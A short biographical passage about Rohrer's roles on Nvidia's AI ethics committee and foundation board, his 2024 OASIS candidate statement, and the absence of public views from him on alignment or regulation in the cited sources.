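Rohrer has served on Nvidia's AI ethics review committee and on the board of the Nvidia Foundation, a nonprofit organisation. His biographies give no dates for either role and describe no decisions he took part in. In his 2024 candidate statement for OASIS, he mentions a "deep interest" in joint work between ethics, security, safety and social science. He also calls for wider access to computing power, which suits Nvidia's commercial interests because the company sells it.

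The sources cited here do not include his views on alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), catastrophic risk or regulation. These subjects may fall outside his public role at Nvidia. Nvidia listed Nikki Pope, its senior director of AI and legal ethics, as its speaker for a 2024 Black Hat panel on AI safety.
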